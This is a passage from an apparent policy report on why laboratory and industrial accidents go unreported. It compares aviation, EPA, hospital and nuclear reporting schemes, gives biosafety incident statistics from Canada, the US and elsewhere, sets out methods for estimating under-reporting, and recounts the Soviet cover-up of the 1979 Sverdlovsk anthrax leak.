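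The immunity is narrow. A pilot who broke a rule avoids a fine or a suspended licence by reporting within ten days, but only if the breach was not deliberate and the pilot has had no other violation for five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or evidence of incompetence. If laboratories copied these terms exactly, a technician could claim immunity for nearly sticking herself with a needle but not for catching plague.

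It is hard to say how much of the reporting the immunity explains, despite the studies GAO cites in its favour. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that pilots knew too little about the system and its immunity, and pilots who did not know about the immunity could not have reported because of it. NASA also publicised the programme, which may itself have increased reporting, and there was no comparison group of pilots without immunity. The move from the FAA to NASA is better evidence that it matters who receives the reports, though it is a single case and the programme was only months old at the time.

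Breaches of confidentiality give clearer evidence because they happened suddenly. When courts forced the release of reports from another voluntary aviation programme, four major US airlines withdrew from it, though they later rejoined. New Zealand's original aviation reporting system failed after a breach. In Australia, a fatal accident led to public pressure for redress, an indirect exposure of reporters' identities and a change in the law. By 2008, an official there said reports had fallen. These are short case histories with little data, but in each case the system lost reports or participants.

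The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation model and also hired NASA to run its version. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and that some of those left because they thought the system ineffective. A trusted recipient was evidently not enough, and one likely reason is that the railway scheme needed companies to take part, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. A national system for laboratories that waited for each university to sign up might also attract few participants.

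### Smaller fines for factories that confess

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy very similar to the discount that Kaplow and Shavell had analysed a year earlier. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid all of the punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation some other way, that part is reduced by 75%. EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

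Companies mostly disclosed minor violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations more often concerned reporting failures, such as missing paperwork, and less often concerned emissions. Companies that audit themselves may have fewer serious violations. The same pattern would also be expected if companies disclose violations when doing so has few consequences, and keep quiet about serious ones that would bring lawsuits and clean-up costs that EPA cannot waive.

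In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Inspectors do not choose their targets at random, so some of the enforcement effect may reflect the kind of facility they visit. Still, the result fits the theory well, since a discount on a fine is worth little to a company that does not expect to be fined.

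The comparison with a university laboratory is fairly close for rule-breaking, and a similar policy would probably bring in reports of lapsed training and incomplete inventories. The comparison is poor for accidents, because an inspector can measure chemicals from a leaking pipe months later, while an infection that a worker recovered from at home may leave nothing that anybody would think to look for.

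### Hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, set up a patient-safety centre in 1999 and a voluntary reporting system soon afterwards. Its hospitals recorded 300 incidents in 2000 and 75,000 in 2005. This 250-fold increase almost certainly reflects broader reporting rather than an equal rise in danger. Before the change, staff were used to reporting only the worst events, such as suicides on the ward or surgery on the wrong part of the body. The new system also included errors that harmed nobody.

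The VA made several other changes at the same time. Nurses could go directly to a patient-safety manager instead of through a supervisor. Clinicians joined the teams that analysed the reports, and saw colleagues look for causes without punishing anyone. The more successful hospitals gave whoever wrote the month's best report a plate of cookies or a cafeteria certificate. The increase is very good evidence that staff had been leaving events unreported, but it does not show which of the changes persuaded them to report more.

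Most reports in the VA were not anonymous. The main system was confidential, but the local safety manager knew who had reported. Staff who did not trust their own hospital could report to NASA instead, with stronger confidentiality and some anonymity, but the hospitals' own system received about 1,000 reports for every one sent to NASA. Perhaps most staff trusted the local manager, or perhaps few wanted to bother with an outside agency. The NASA system may still have been worthwhile, because a report that someone was afraid to make locally may be more useful than a hundred routine ones. The VA closed the NASA system in 2009 to save money.

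From 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals went further by investigating possible errors, admitting confirmed ones to the injured patients and offering compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that after the program began, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Legal costs and compensation also fell.

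The study's results should give some reassurance to managers who fear that honesty will ruin them. However, malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years, and the study had no matched hospital for comparison. The university employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could admit fault and pay without first persuading an outside insurer. Many universities could not do that after a laboratory accident. Unlike an injured patient, who is already in the hospital's care, a laboratory's neighbour may not know there is anything to ask about.

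Apology laws were meant to achieve some of the same benefit for less money. Most US states have passed one, and they stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, studied a national insurer's malpractice claims covering 90% of the doctors in one specialty over eight years. The laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment among doctors who did not regularly operate, and made no substantial difference among surgeons. A patient who hears an apology learns that something went wrong and can then look for other evidence, so a law that excludes only the apology leaves most of the financial cost of admitting an error in place. Michigan's patients also received an explanation and an offer of money.

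### More accidents, or more candour?

If a laboratory files ten accident reports one year and thirty the next, its workers may have become more careless or more honest, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

Researchers can look at how serious the reported events are. A death or a fire is hard to hide, so a change in candour should mainly affect reports of minor events. If reports rise from 100 to 1,000 while the serious ones among them go from 10 to 11, greater candour is a likelier explanation than more accidents. This is roughly the pattern in the US nuclear industry, whose safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has received more reports over the years while the proportion of serious ones has declined. INPO now treats a fall in a plant's reports as a possible warning that managers have stopped supporting reporting. The method works less well for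 biological laboratories. In early studies, as many as 80% of reported laboratory infections could not be traced to any particular event, so even a serious accident there may be easy to miss.

Researchers can also measure harm without relying on the reports. Wei and Heim cite work by Kesari on US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% under these laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Consumers complained whether or not the companies were candid, so the declines are evidence of less harm. They also suggest that compulsory reporting can make companies more careful, which a voluntary system is less likely to do.

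Researchers can also compare several lists of the same events. One study estimated that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten other sources contribute. Air traffic staff, for example, report some events that nobody else does and add detail to others. A biological laboratory usually has no second list, and nobody can check its corridors for plague the way a nuclear safety officer can check for radiation. GAO points out that such an officer can find radiation on a telephone outside the controlled area and know that somebody broke the rules.

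The best laboratory example is weak. In 2008, US officials sent laboratories handling especially dangerous pathogens and toxins detailed guidance on which events to report. Reports then rose to about 130 a year, and CDC attributed the increase to better awareness and compliance. That is plausible, because very few of the reports involved a confirmed release. But CDC also oversees these laboratories, so it had reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that accidents had become more common.

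### Which protection does what

Immunity and reduced penalties both limit how authorities punish someone who reports, but neither protects that person from a supervisor's anger or a newspaper story. A reduced penalty keeps some of the deterrent, which makes it easier to defend politically than immunity, but EPA's experience suggests that it attracts minor cases.

Confidentiality protects people who report accidents from press coverage, and partly from their supervisors. It is the easiest protection to lose, because most of the laws that provide it make exceptions for legislators or the police. After CDC gave Congress details of laboratory accidents, someone leaked the names of institutions to the press, and the agency now removes identifying details before sharing such information. Even that may not be enough, because when one university published its laboratories' reports online without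 names, other scientists could often work out who was involved from the pathogen and the experiment.

Anonymous reporting protects the reporter against lawyers better than confidential reporting does, but it rules out follow-up questions and lets managers dismiss the report as the work of a troublemaker. Wei and Heim cite evidence that people worry about being identified even in anonymous systems. GAO suggests running confidential and anonymous reporting side by side where workers are afraid but analysts need detail.

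Feedback works by giving people a reason to report. Workers who never see results tend to conclude that reporting is a waste of time. US nuclear plants handle an estimated 400,000 concerns a year from their own staff, whose identities are not kept confidential from the plant. INPO's liaison told GAO that the key was letting workers see the corrections their reports led to. Plant managers have strong reasons to encourage reporting, since INPO scores each plant partly on its reporting system and the score can affect insurance premiums. Very few universities face comparable incentives. Feedback alone would also do little for a technician who expects to lose her job for reporting.

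### Does protection shield wrongdoers?

Protections for people who report accidents can be misused. A careless worker may file a report to escape punishment, and a company may use a confidential system to hide its failures from the people it put at risk. Some FAA staff suspected that pilots' reports were biased because pilots wanted immunity. The Australian public's demand for redress after a fatal crash was not unreasonable either.

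The limits on the pilots' immunity partly answer this objection, because the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule even if it imposes no penalty. There is also some evidence that companies that confess deserve lighter treatment. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations to the EPA later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections away from these facilities, which would have been a serious mistake if the confessions had been meant to mislead them.

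The objection is stronger when the confidentiality protects an institution. INPO does not publish its safety scores, and a US appeals court ruled in 1992 that the nuclear regulator could keep INPO's reports from the public. In 2002, after INPO had left plants to assess their own safety culture, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. Publishing the scores might not have prevented the damage, but people living nearby could not see how INPO rated the plant. A reporting system can protect a worker's identity without hiding the institution's record, at least where the laboratory is large enough for the worker not to be obvious.

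Wei and Heim observe that few systems succeed at both learning from accidents and holding people accountable for them, because fines discourage the reports that learning depends on. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Aviation has separate systems, in which NASA collects near-miss reports in confidence and public investigators deal with crashes.

### Adapting these systems to laboratories and AI developers

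GAO's design for biological laboratories follows the same division. Its voluntary system would accept reports of hazards, near misses and less serious accidents from any worker, including cleaners and security guards, in the worker's own words. The worker could choose to report to an internal office or an outside body. Reports would not have to go through a supervisor, since each person in the chain may decide that an event is not worth passing on. A central body would send the lessons to every laboratory. One university's biosafety staff told GAO that their researchers had at first feared punishment for reporting and came to trust the system once they saw safety improve, but GAO gives no figures for this.

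GAO also urged the two agencies that oversee work with dangerous pathogens to consider limited immunity for laboratories that report a theft, loss or release. Both replied that they had no legal authority to offer it. GAO disagreed, because the law sets only maximum fines, $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution, so officials could impose smaller fines on those who had reported properly. Smaller fines would be closer to EPA's discount than to the pilots' immunity.

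Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI developers. Airlines worked with the FAA and labour unions on several of the voluntary programmes, but AI companies have virtually no unions. AI companies also compete closely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which investigators might need to understand an accident. A close partnership between regulator and industry, which helped in aviation, could let a few powerful AI companies shape the rules in their favour. Vague rules would also cause problems. When US officials asked car manufacturers for documents about safety defects without clearly specifying what they wanted, some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied.

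## What surveys and official accident counts show, and what they miss

A laboratory accident can stay out of the public record because nobody noticed it, a worker noticed it but didn't report it, or the institution recorded it but told no one outside. Researchers studying these missing accidents have mostly asked laboratory staff, who can describe accidents they didn't report but not ones they never noticed.

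### What laboratory staff say

Manheim's *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices* describes a 19-question survey sent in January 2020 to the email list of ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety officers. Sixty officers completed it, including 41 who were responsible for at least one laboratory at biosafety level 3. Of the 60, 49 (82%) agreed that significant disincentives keep workers from reporting. Among those 49, 59% selected loss of funding as a concern, 51% loss of a job, 51% the difficulty of reporting and similar factors, and 49% social pressure. The same number of officers (82%) agreed that workers understood that reporting protected their own safety. Only nine said that monitoring made it infeasible for a worker to hide an accident.

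Most of the officers (63%) said that the reports workers do file usually stay inside the institution. That figure may overstate the secrecy, since the officers described more outside reporting when Manheim asked about high-risk events. One officer guessed that staff reported far fewer than 5% of near misses but perhaps more than 95% of incidents with the most dangerous pathogens. The higher rate is what one would expect, since those pathogens have the strictest rules and frighten people most.

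The sample is small and self-selected. An earlier survey of the association's members and contacts had found 712 people with responsibility for biosafety, so the response rate was about 9%. The share of those 712 who see disincentives would be 7% if none of the nonrespondents saw any, and 98% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range much. Officers who worry about concealment may have been more likely to answer, and so may officers who are proud of their laboratories. No respondent listed a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest, although officers from such laboratories are prominent on the email list. The only two respondents with more than 100 people working at level 3 left the question about level 4 blank. Manheim thinks they may have done so deliberately, because there are so few level 4 laboratories that an answer could identify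 them.

The officers were also giving their opinion of other people's behaviour. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (Lessa, Succi and da Silva, 2025) compared workers' accounts of their own accidents with official records. In 2020, 53 of the 134 animal workers at an institute that supplies laboratory animals for the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation (Fiocruz), a Brazilian research body, filled in a questionnaire. They described 29 accidents between 2014 and 2019 and said they had reported 18 of them. The official records contained only 16, so 13 of the 29 accidents (45%) were missing, while the workers said they had left 11 (38%) unreported. The workers may have misremembered reporting the other two, or they may have told a supervisor who never filed the form.

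About half of the missing accidents were scratches and bites. None of the five scratches that workers described appeared in the records, and only two of the four bites did. The institute's records for those years list 45 accidents, including 12 cuts that involved no biological material, eight trips or falls, and one scratch. Someone planning safety training from those records would focus on cuts and falls, even though 30% of the workers surveyed handled monkeys or other primates, whose scratches can transmit disease.

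Fourteen workers gave reasons for not reporting an accident. Eight said that it was minor, two were unwilling to report it, two said there was no protocol for treating it, one complained of bureaucracy, and one said that such accidents happened too often. Nobody mentioned fear of losing their job, though that could be why two were unwilling. Among workers who had had accidents, 8 of 16 permanent employees had reported one, compared with 11 of 16 outsourced workers. This is the reverse of the pattern among Chinese nurses, but with so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

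The way researchers ask about reasons also affects the answers. Tang and colleagues asked 232 nurses who had not reported exposures to rate a list of possible reasons. Fear of being blamed or judged careless was a major reason for 45% of them, while only 22% gave the same weight to a belief that the risk was negligible. But when the nurses had to pick their single most important reason, the most common choice, at 14%, was that the process was too long or complicated. At Fiocruz, some of the researchers worked for the office that should have received the missing reports, so a worker who had not reported a scratch had some reason to tell them it was trivial.

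Memory errors can make the Fiocruz figure too low or too high. Suppose a worker had ten accidents in six years and reported six of them. If she has forgotten three of the four unreported ones, she will describe seven accidents with only one unreported, and her rate of under-reporting will seem to be 14% instead of 40%. Underestimates like this are probably more common than overestimates, since people forget minor accidents and also tend not to report them. But if she reported a bite in 2013 and misremembers it as happening in 2014, researchers will look for it in the wrong year and may count it as unreported.

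*Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* (Burmen and Osoga, 2015) surveyed 116 laboratory staff from 108 health facilities at a national biosafety training course. Eighty-nine had experienced at least one hazardous incident, and 56 of those (63%) said they had reported it. Only 25 of the 116 worked at a facility that had a mechanism for reporting exposures. At least 31 of the 56 must therefore have reported without one, presumably by telling a supervisor, and those reports could not have reached a national count. Staff who attend a biosafety course may be more careful than their colleagues, so 63% may be too high for Kenyan laboratories in general.

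An anonymous survey in Belgium found 94 laboratory-acquired infections between 2007 and 2012, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* (Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, 2018). *Salmonella* caused 23% of them, and *Mycobacterium*, the group of bacteria that includes the cause of tuberculosis, caused 16%. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody could check the cases, and some of the *Salmonella* infections could have come from undercooked chicken rather than the laboratory.

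### Canada's mandatory count

Canada has one of the few national systems that cover laboratory exposures in general. Anyone who works with germs that can cause human disease needs a licence, and since December 2015 licence holders have had to report incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada. They must report any exposure of a person to a germ or toxin, and any germ they lose, release, or discover they are not licensed to hold. Agency staff check each report, and the laboratory later sends a follow-up on the causes and any corrections. Officials then exclude cases in which nobody was exposed or that the law doesn't cover.

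Licence holders must also keep an internal record of all incidents, which inspectors compare with the reports the agency has received. This deters laboratories from recording an accident without reporting it, but it also gives a laboratory that wants to hide an accident a reason not to record it.

According to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, the agency received 928 reports from 2016 to 2022. It confirmed 361 exposure incidents, which affected 781 people, and 355 incidents without exposure. Most of the latter involved germs that a laboratory had grown by accident or had no licence to hold. Twenty-five of the exposed people had a suspected or confirmed infection, and three more developed antibodies but showed no other sign of infection. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025)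 and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) give the later figures.

| Year | Confirmed exposure incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 43 | 51.5 |
| 2017 | 42 | 46.4 |
| 2018 | 93 | 94.4 |
| 2019 | 61 | 61.2 |
| 2020 | 39 | 39.0 |
| 2021 | 44 | 42.8 |
| 2022 | 39 | 37.2 |
| 2023 | 63 | 61.5 |
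| 2024 | 71 | 67.5 |

The rate doubled in 2018, and the agency says it cannot tell whether laboratories had more incidents or reported more of them. Minor incidents made up 57% of that year's total, compared with 48% over the seven years, which points slightly towards better reporting, because minor incidents are the easiest to leave out. But laboratories rate severity themselves, and they rated only two incidents "major" in seven years, too few to show whether serious accidents also increased.

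The low figures for 2020 to 2022 coincide with the pandemic, when some laboratories closed or kept most of their staff at home. Officials attribute the later rise partly to the return to normal work and partly to webinars, courses and inspections that taught laboratories how to report. In 2024, laboratories reported after a median delay of five days, the shortest since 2020. But the 2024 rate was not statistically distinguishable from the average for 2016 to 2023, so there may be no trend.

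Differences between sectors are larger and harder to interpret. Between 2016 and 2023, academic laboratories reported an average of 107 exposure incidents a year per 1,000 licences, compared with 11.5 for private companies. Companies may be safer, or do less hazardous work under each licence, or report less. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35% of the people affected at companies were in incidents of moderate severity, the highest share in any sector and about twice the national figure. This could be because companies report mainly their worse accidents or because they work with more dangerous germs, but the sample is small, with 100 people affected at companies in nine years. The agency says it cannot determine how much any sector under-reports.

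The infections suggest that people miss some exposures. By the end of 2024 the system had recorded 1,058 affected people, of whom 36 had a suspected or confirmed infection or had developed antibodies. For 11 of those 36, nobody could say how the germ had reached them, compared with about one in ten of the others. A third of the 36 saw an occupational health service within a week of exposure, compared with 62% of the others. In at least some of these cases, people probably looked for an accident only after someone fell ill.

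### The American count for dangerous agents

CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees work with especially dangerous germs and toxins, known as "select agents". At the end of 2024, the programme had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with permission to handle these agents. Its officials made 196 inspections that year and suspended no registrations. In a summary of its findings, the programme says that few incidents were reported that year and that none posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture.

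*Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*, by the activist group Judicial Watch, quotes the government programme's own report to Congress for 2019, which counted 13 losses, 219 releases and no thefts. None of the releases caused illness. The programme uses "release" for possible exposures of workers inside the laboratory as well as for escapes. Another of the programme's reports attributes 138 releases to work outside a safety cabinet or other protective equipment, and only ten to needle-sticks or similar exposures. In most of those 138, someone had probably opened a culture on an ordinary bench before realising what it was.

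The programme also states that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. This excludes the Chicago researcher Malcolm Casadaban, who died of plague he caught at work in 2009, because he was using a weakened strain that the rules exempt. Readers could easily take the statement to mean that no American laboratory worker has died of plague in that time.

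The inspectors general of the two departments also run confidential systems through which laboratory staff and members of the public can report problems with these agents. The programme mentions one such report for 2024, although nearly 9,000 people are approved to handle select agents. There may have been little to complain about, people may have complained to their own institutions instead, or few may have heard of the systems.

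### Accidents that reach print

Most countries have no comparable figures. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* names Canada, the United Kingdom and several other European countries as having formal reporting systems, along with the United States for select agents. *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries* reports that veterinary laboratories in Thailand had no duty to report infections and no mechanism for doing so. Researchers studying accidents worldwide therefore have to gather cases from journals, official reports and newspapers.

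*Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a Chatham House paper (Ross and Harper, 2023), summarises the broadest recent search for publicly reported accidents. An international team looked for accidents reported between 2000 and 2021 and found 309 infected people in 94 reports, and 16 escapes of germs from laboratories. Earlier researchers had found nearly 4,000 laboratory infections up to 1976. The difference between these totals does not measure how much safer laboratories became, because the earlier totals cover a longer period and come partly from surveys that asked laboratories about infections they had never published. Of 3,921 infections collected between 1935 and 1974, only 2,465 had appeared in print, according to Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, so a search of publications alone would have missed more than a third of them.

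The share of infections that gets published may be much smaller now. The 309 published infections average about 15 a year worldwide, while the Belgian survey found about 16 a year in a country of 11 million people. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey probably picked up mild cases that no journal would publish, and some of its cases may not have come from the laboratory. Even after correcting for these differences, Belgium could not plausibly account for all the world's laboratory infections. Canada's mandatory system recorded only about four infections a year in a much larger population, which suggests that anonymous staff surveys may find cases that mandatory reporting by institutions misses.

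Published reports are also a poor guide to where accidents happen. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell found 27 published reports of laboratory infections in the Asia-Pacific region between 1982 and 2016. Seven came from Australia and only two from China. They searched only in English, and poorer countries have fewer laboratories that handle dangerous germs, but they also think those countries probably under-report heavily. Australia probably has more published reports because its laboratories publish more of their accidents.

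*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, by Manheim and Lewis, lists 71 events found in journals, books, news stories and documents released under freedom-of-information laws. It covers only germs that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards, and it includes deliberate attacks and weapons programmes as well as research. An earlier review of the medical literature contained only three of the 71 events. The select agent programme's reports for 2003 to 2006 did not include many incidents that one activist group had found for those years, or several events that had been in the news.

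The total of 71 means little because the events range from three missing plague-infected mice to an influenza outbreak that infected millions. The table also contains errors, such as listing smallpox as a bacterium. Two entries each describe one *Brucella* infection at an unnamed American laboratory between 2003 and 2006, and without the laboratory's name a reader cannot tell whether they are the same case. The list is more useful for showing how little the sources overlap. When each new source adds events that the others missed, many more probably remain to be found. Manheim and Lewis call their count a lower bound.

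### Twenty reports against two

Suppose a newspaper obtains the accident reports that two university laboratories filed last year, 20 from one and two from the other. The first laboratory is large. Its staff spent 150,000 hours working with germs, had 25 incidents and reported 80% of them. The second is small. Its staff spent 30,000 hours on such work, had 20 incidents and reported 10% of them.

| | Candid laboratory | Silent laboratory |
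|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 20 | 2 |
| Hours of work with germs | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| Reports per 10,000 hours | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Share of incidents reported | 80% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 25 | 20 |
| Actual incidents per 10,000 hours | 1.7 | 6.7 |

The newspaper would conclude that the first laboratory was ten times as dangerous as the second. If it adjusted for hours worked, it would still conclude that the first was twice as dangerous, although an hour's work in the second is four times as risky as an hour in the first. To compare laboratories, outsiders need to know how much work each one does and what share of incidents its staff report, and they usually know neither.

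An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of work done, which statisticians call the denominator. Canada divides by the number of licences because it has no better figure, but one licence may cover a hospital laboratory with a large staff and another a company with three employees. The Canadian agency does not collect the number of workers or the hours they work. It knows that technicians made up 74.5% of the people affected up to 2024, but not what share of all laboratory workers are technicians, so it cannot say whether they run a higher risk than students or professors. The American programme has a better denominator, the number of people allowed to handle select agents, but some of them may enter the laboratory every day and others once a year.

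Ritterson and Casagrande wrote in 2017 that nobody seemed to know how many high-containment laboratories the United States had. NIH had hired their firm to estimate the risk of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, including the absolute probability of an accident. The data for an absolute figure did not exist, so they could say only that some experiments were riskier than others. They found just one source of measurements of human error in biological laboratories, and had to take most of their error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

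The right denominator also depends on the question. Two laboratories might each have five needle-sticks in a year, one with 50 workers who gave 50,000 injections and the other with ten workers who gave 100,000. A worker in the second laboratory is five times as likely to prick herself during the year, which matters to her and her insurer. But each injection there is half as risky, so the second laboratory may well have the better technique.

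A published zero raises the same problem. Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories issue a public report every quarter, and the one for July to September 2020 (NEIDL, 2021) consists of an empty table and the words "NO INCIDENTS". If incidents happen at random and staff report all of them, a laboratory that averages four a year will still have a clean quarter 37% of the time, compared with 78% for a laboratory that averages one a year. A clean quarter is therefore only about twice as likely at the safer laboratory, while two years of clean quarters are about 400 times as likely there and so are strong evidence of a lower incident rate. But a laboratory whose staff report nothing will also publish zeros every quarter, so a long run of them reassures outsiders only if they have another reason to trust the reporting.

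### How to measure what goes unreported

Inspectors could measure part of the under-reporting with checks they already make. If Canadian inspectors found 200 incidents in laboratories' internal records and the agency had received reports of 170, institutions would be failing to pass on 15% of the incidents they knew about. The agency makes these comparisons but says it has not been able to establish the extent of under-reporting. An auditor could also look for accidents that workers kept from their employer by comparing the internal records with clinic visits and compensation claims. Two officers in Manheim's survey mentioned that their institutions already report injuries to the insurer that pays such claims.

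Blood tests can find infections that nobody noticed. A laboratory takes a sample when a worker starts the job and another every six or twelve months, and looks for new antibodies to the germs she handles. If eight of 400 workers developed such antibodies in a year and only two of the eight had reported an exposure, the reporting system would have missed six infections. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell point out that reports of infections mostly reflect people who fell visibly ill, and that laboratories rarely collect data on infections without symptoms. The tests work best for germs that are rare outside the laboratory. Antibodies to Ebola in a Boston technician who has not had an Ebola vaccine or travelled to an affected area would be hard to explain except by a laboratory infection, but antibodies to influenza would not show that she was infected at work. The tests also cannot detect near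 misses or exposures that did not lead to infection, which make up the great majority of incidents.

Matching two lists of accidents can give an estimate of the total, including accidents on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. At Fiocruz, the official records included 16 of the 29 accidents that workers described, or 55%. If they included the same share of all accidents at the institute, the 45 accidents on record would imply a total of about 82 (45 × 29 / 16).

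The estimate is reliable only if the two lists are independent, meaning that an accident on one list is no more likely than any other accident to be on the second. That is doubtful at Fiocruz, because a worker who filled in a form and saw a doctor will remember the accident better than one who wiped off a scratch and carried on. The lists then overlap too much, which lowers the estimate, so 82 is more likely to be too low than too high. Fear would also lower the estimate, since a worker who hides an accident from her employer may hide it from a researcher too. The 53 volunteers may also have differed from the 81 colleagues who did not take part.

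Matching also requires enough detail to recognise the same accident in both sources. The Fiocruz researchers could match accidents because they had access to the institute's records. Outsiders working from public documents on the most dangerous pathogens often can't see the laboratory's name or the date, because these have been removed under secrecy rules.

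## Past accidents that governments denied, delayed or admitted

Accident counts depend on someone reporting each accident. For a large accident, investigators can sometimes also check official statements against graves, weather records and the papers of officials who discussed what to say. The most thoroughly studied case is a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet Union, which the government blamed on contaminated meat for more than a decade.

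### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people now called Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them south over a residential district and a ceramics factory. The first recorded victim fell ill two days later, and new cases appeared for six weeks. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The cause of the escape is less certain, but people from the Soviet weapons programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

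*The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) reproduces a leaflet, dated 18 April 1979 and printed in 20,000 copies, in which local officials warned residents not to buy meat from private sellers. The leaflet mentioned that anthrax has a lung form, but explained only how people catch the skin and intestinal forms. Health teams gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible, and fire brigades washed down buildings and trees. Officials could thus do a good deal for the public without admitting the cause, but the false explanation probably still did harm. Some victims fell ill more than a month after breathing in the spores, and if doctors had known about the cloud of spores, they could have offered antibiotics to everyone who had been under it.

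Rumours of a germ accident reached a Russian-language publication in Frankfurt by October 1979. In March 1980 the US Embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry replied within days that livestock had caught anthrax naturally and people had eaten the meat. A Soviet medical journal published the same account in May, without saying how many people had fallen ill or that anyone had died. Soviet physicians did not give figures until 1988, when they told an American audience that there had been 96 cases and 64 deaths. They attributed the outbreak to a 29-ton lot of bone meal that a plant had sold as animal feed without sterilising it properly.

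The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, so admitting to an anthrax leak at Compound 19, a military site, would have invited accusations that it was breaking the treaty. People lower down had their own reasons to lie. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who led the later investigation, says in Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that he is sure the lie began at Compound 19. Its commander would otherwise have had to tell Moscow that he had killed dozens of citizens and drawn the world's attention to his laboratory. That is plausible, but Meselson infers it from the commander's position, not from any record of what the commander said.

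### Why some Western scientists believed the meat story

After visiting Moscow in 1986, the Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg wrote that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. In 1988 Meselson, who had studied the classified evidence for the CIA in 1980, called the Soviet physicians' account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He now says he was mostly reporting what the physicians had told him and had no firm belief either way, but his 1988 article also said the American version needed an objective review.

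There were good reasons to take the meat story seriously. A cloud of spores passes in hours, and according to textbooks anthrax develops within about a week, yet people in Sverdlovsk kept falling ill until mid-May. Meat kept in a refrigerator could explain the delay. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, with 35 recorded outbreaks between 1956 and 1968, and contaminated sausage was the probable cause of 27 deaths in another Soviet city in 1927. Doctors can hardly tell intestinal from inhaled anthrax by symptoms alone, because the same toxin spreads through the body in both. An American physicist who was working in Sverdlovsk that April noticed nothing unusual. The US government had also damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge it could not substantiate.

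The false account explained better than the true one why almost no children fell ill. The Soviet physicians said that families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work, and that children ate inspected meat at school. Meselson and colleagues, who later proved that the spores were airborne, could not explain why nobody with inhaled anthrax was younger than 24, though they suggested that older people might be more susceptible.

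American intelligence analysts were right about the source of the outbreak but wrong about some of the evidence. A CIA memorandum cited as evidence against the Soviets that the army had handled the outbreak almost alone, but Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the medical response. The analysts also supposed that a second wave of victims had eaten contaminated beef, to explain why the deaths went on for so long. A sceptic who found these mistakes could have wrongly concluded that the whole accusation was false.

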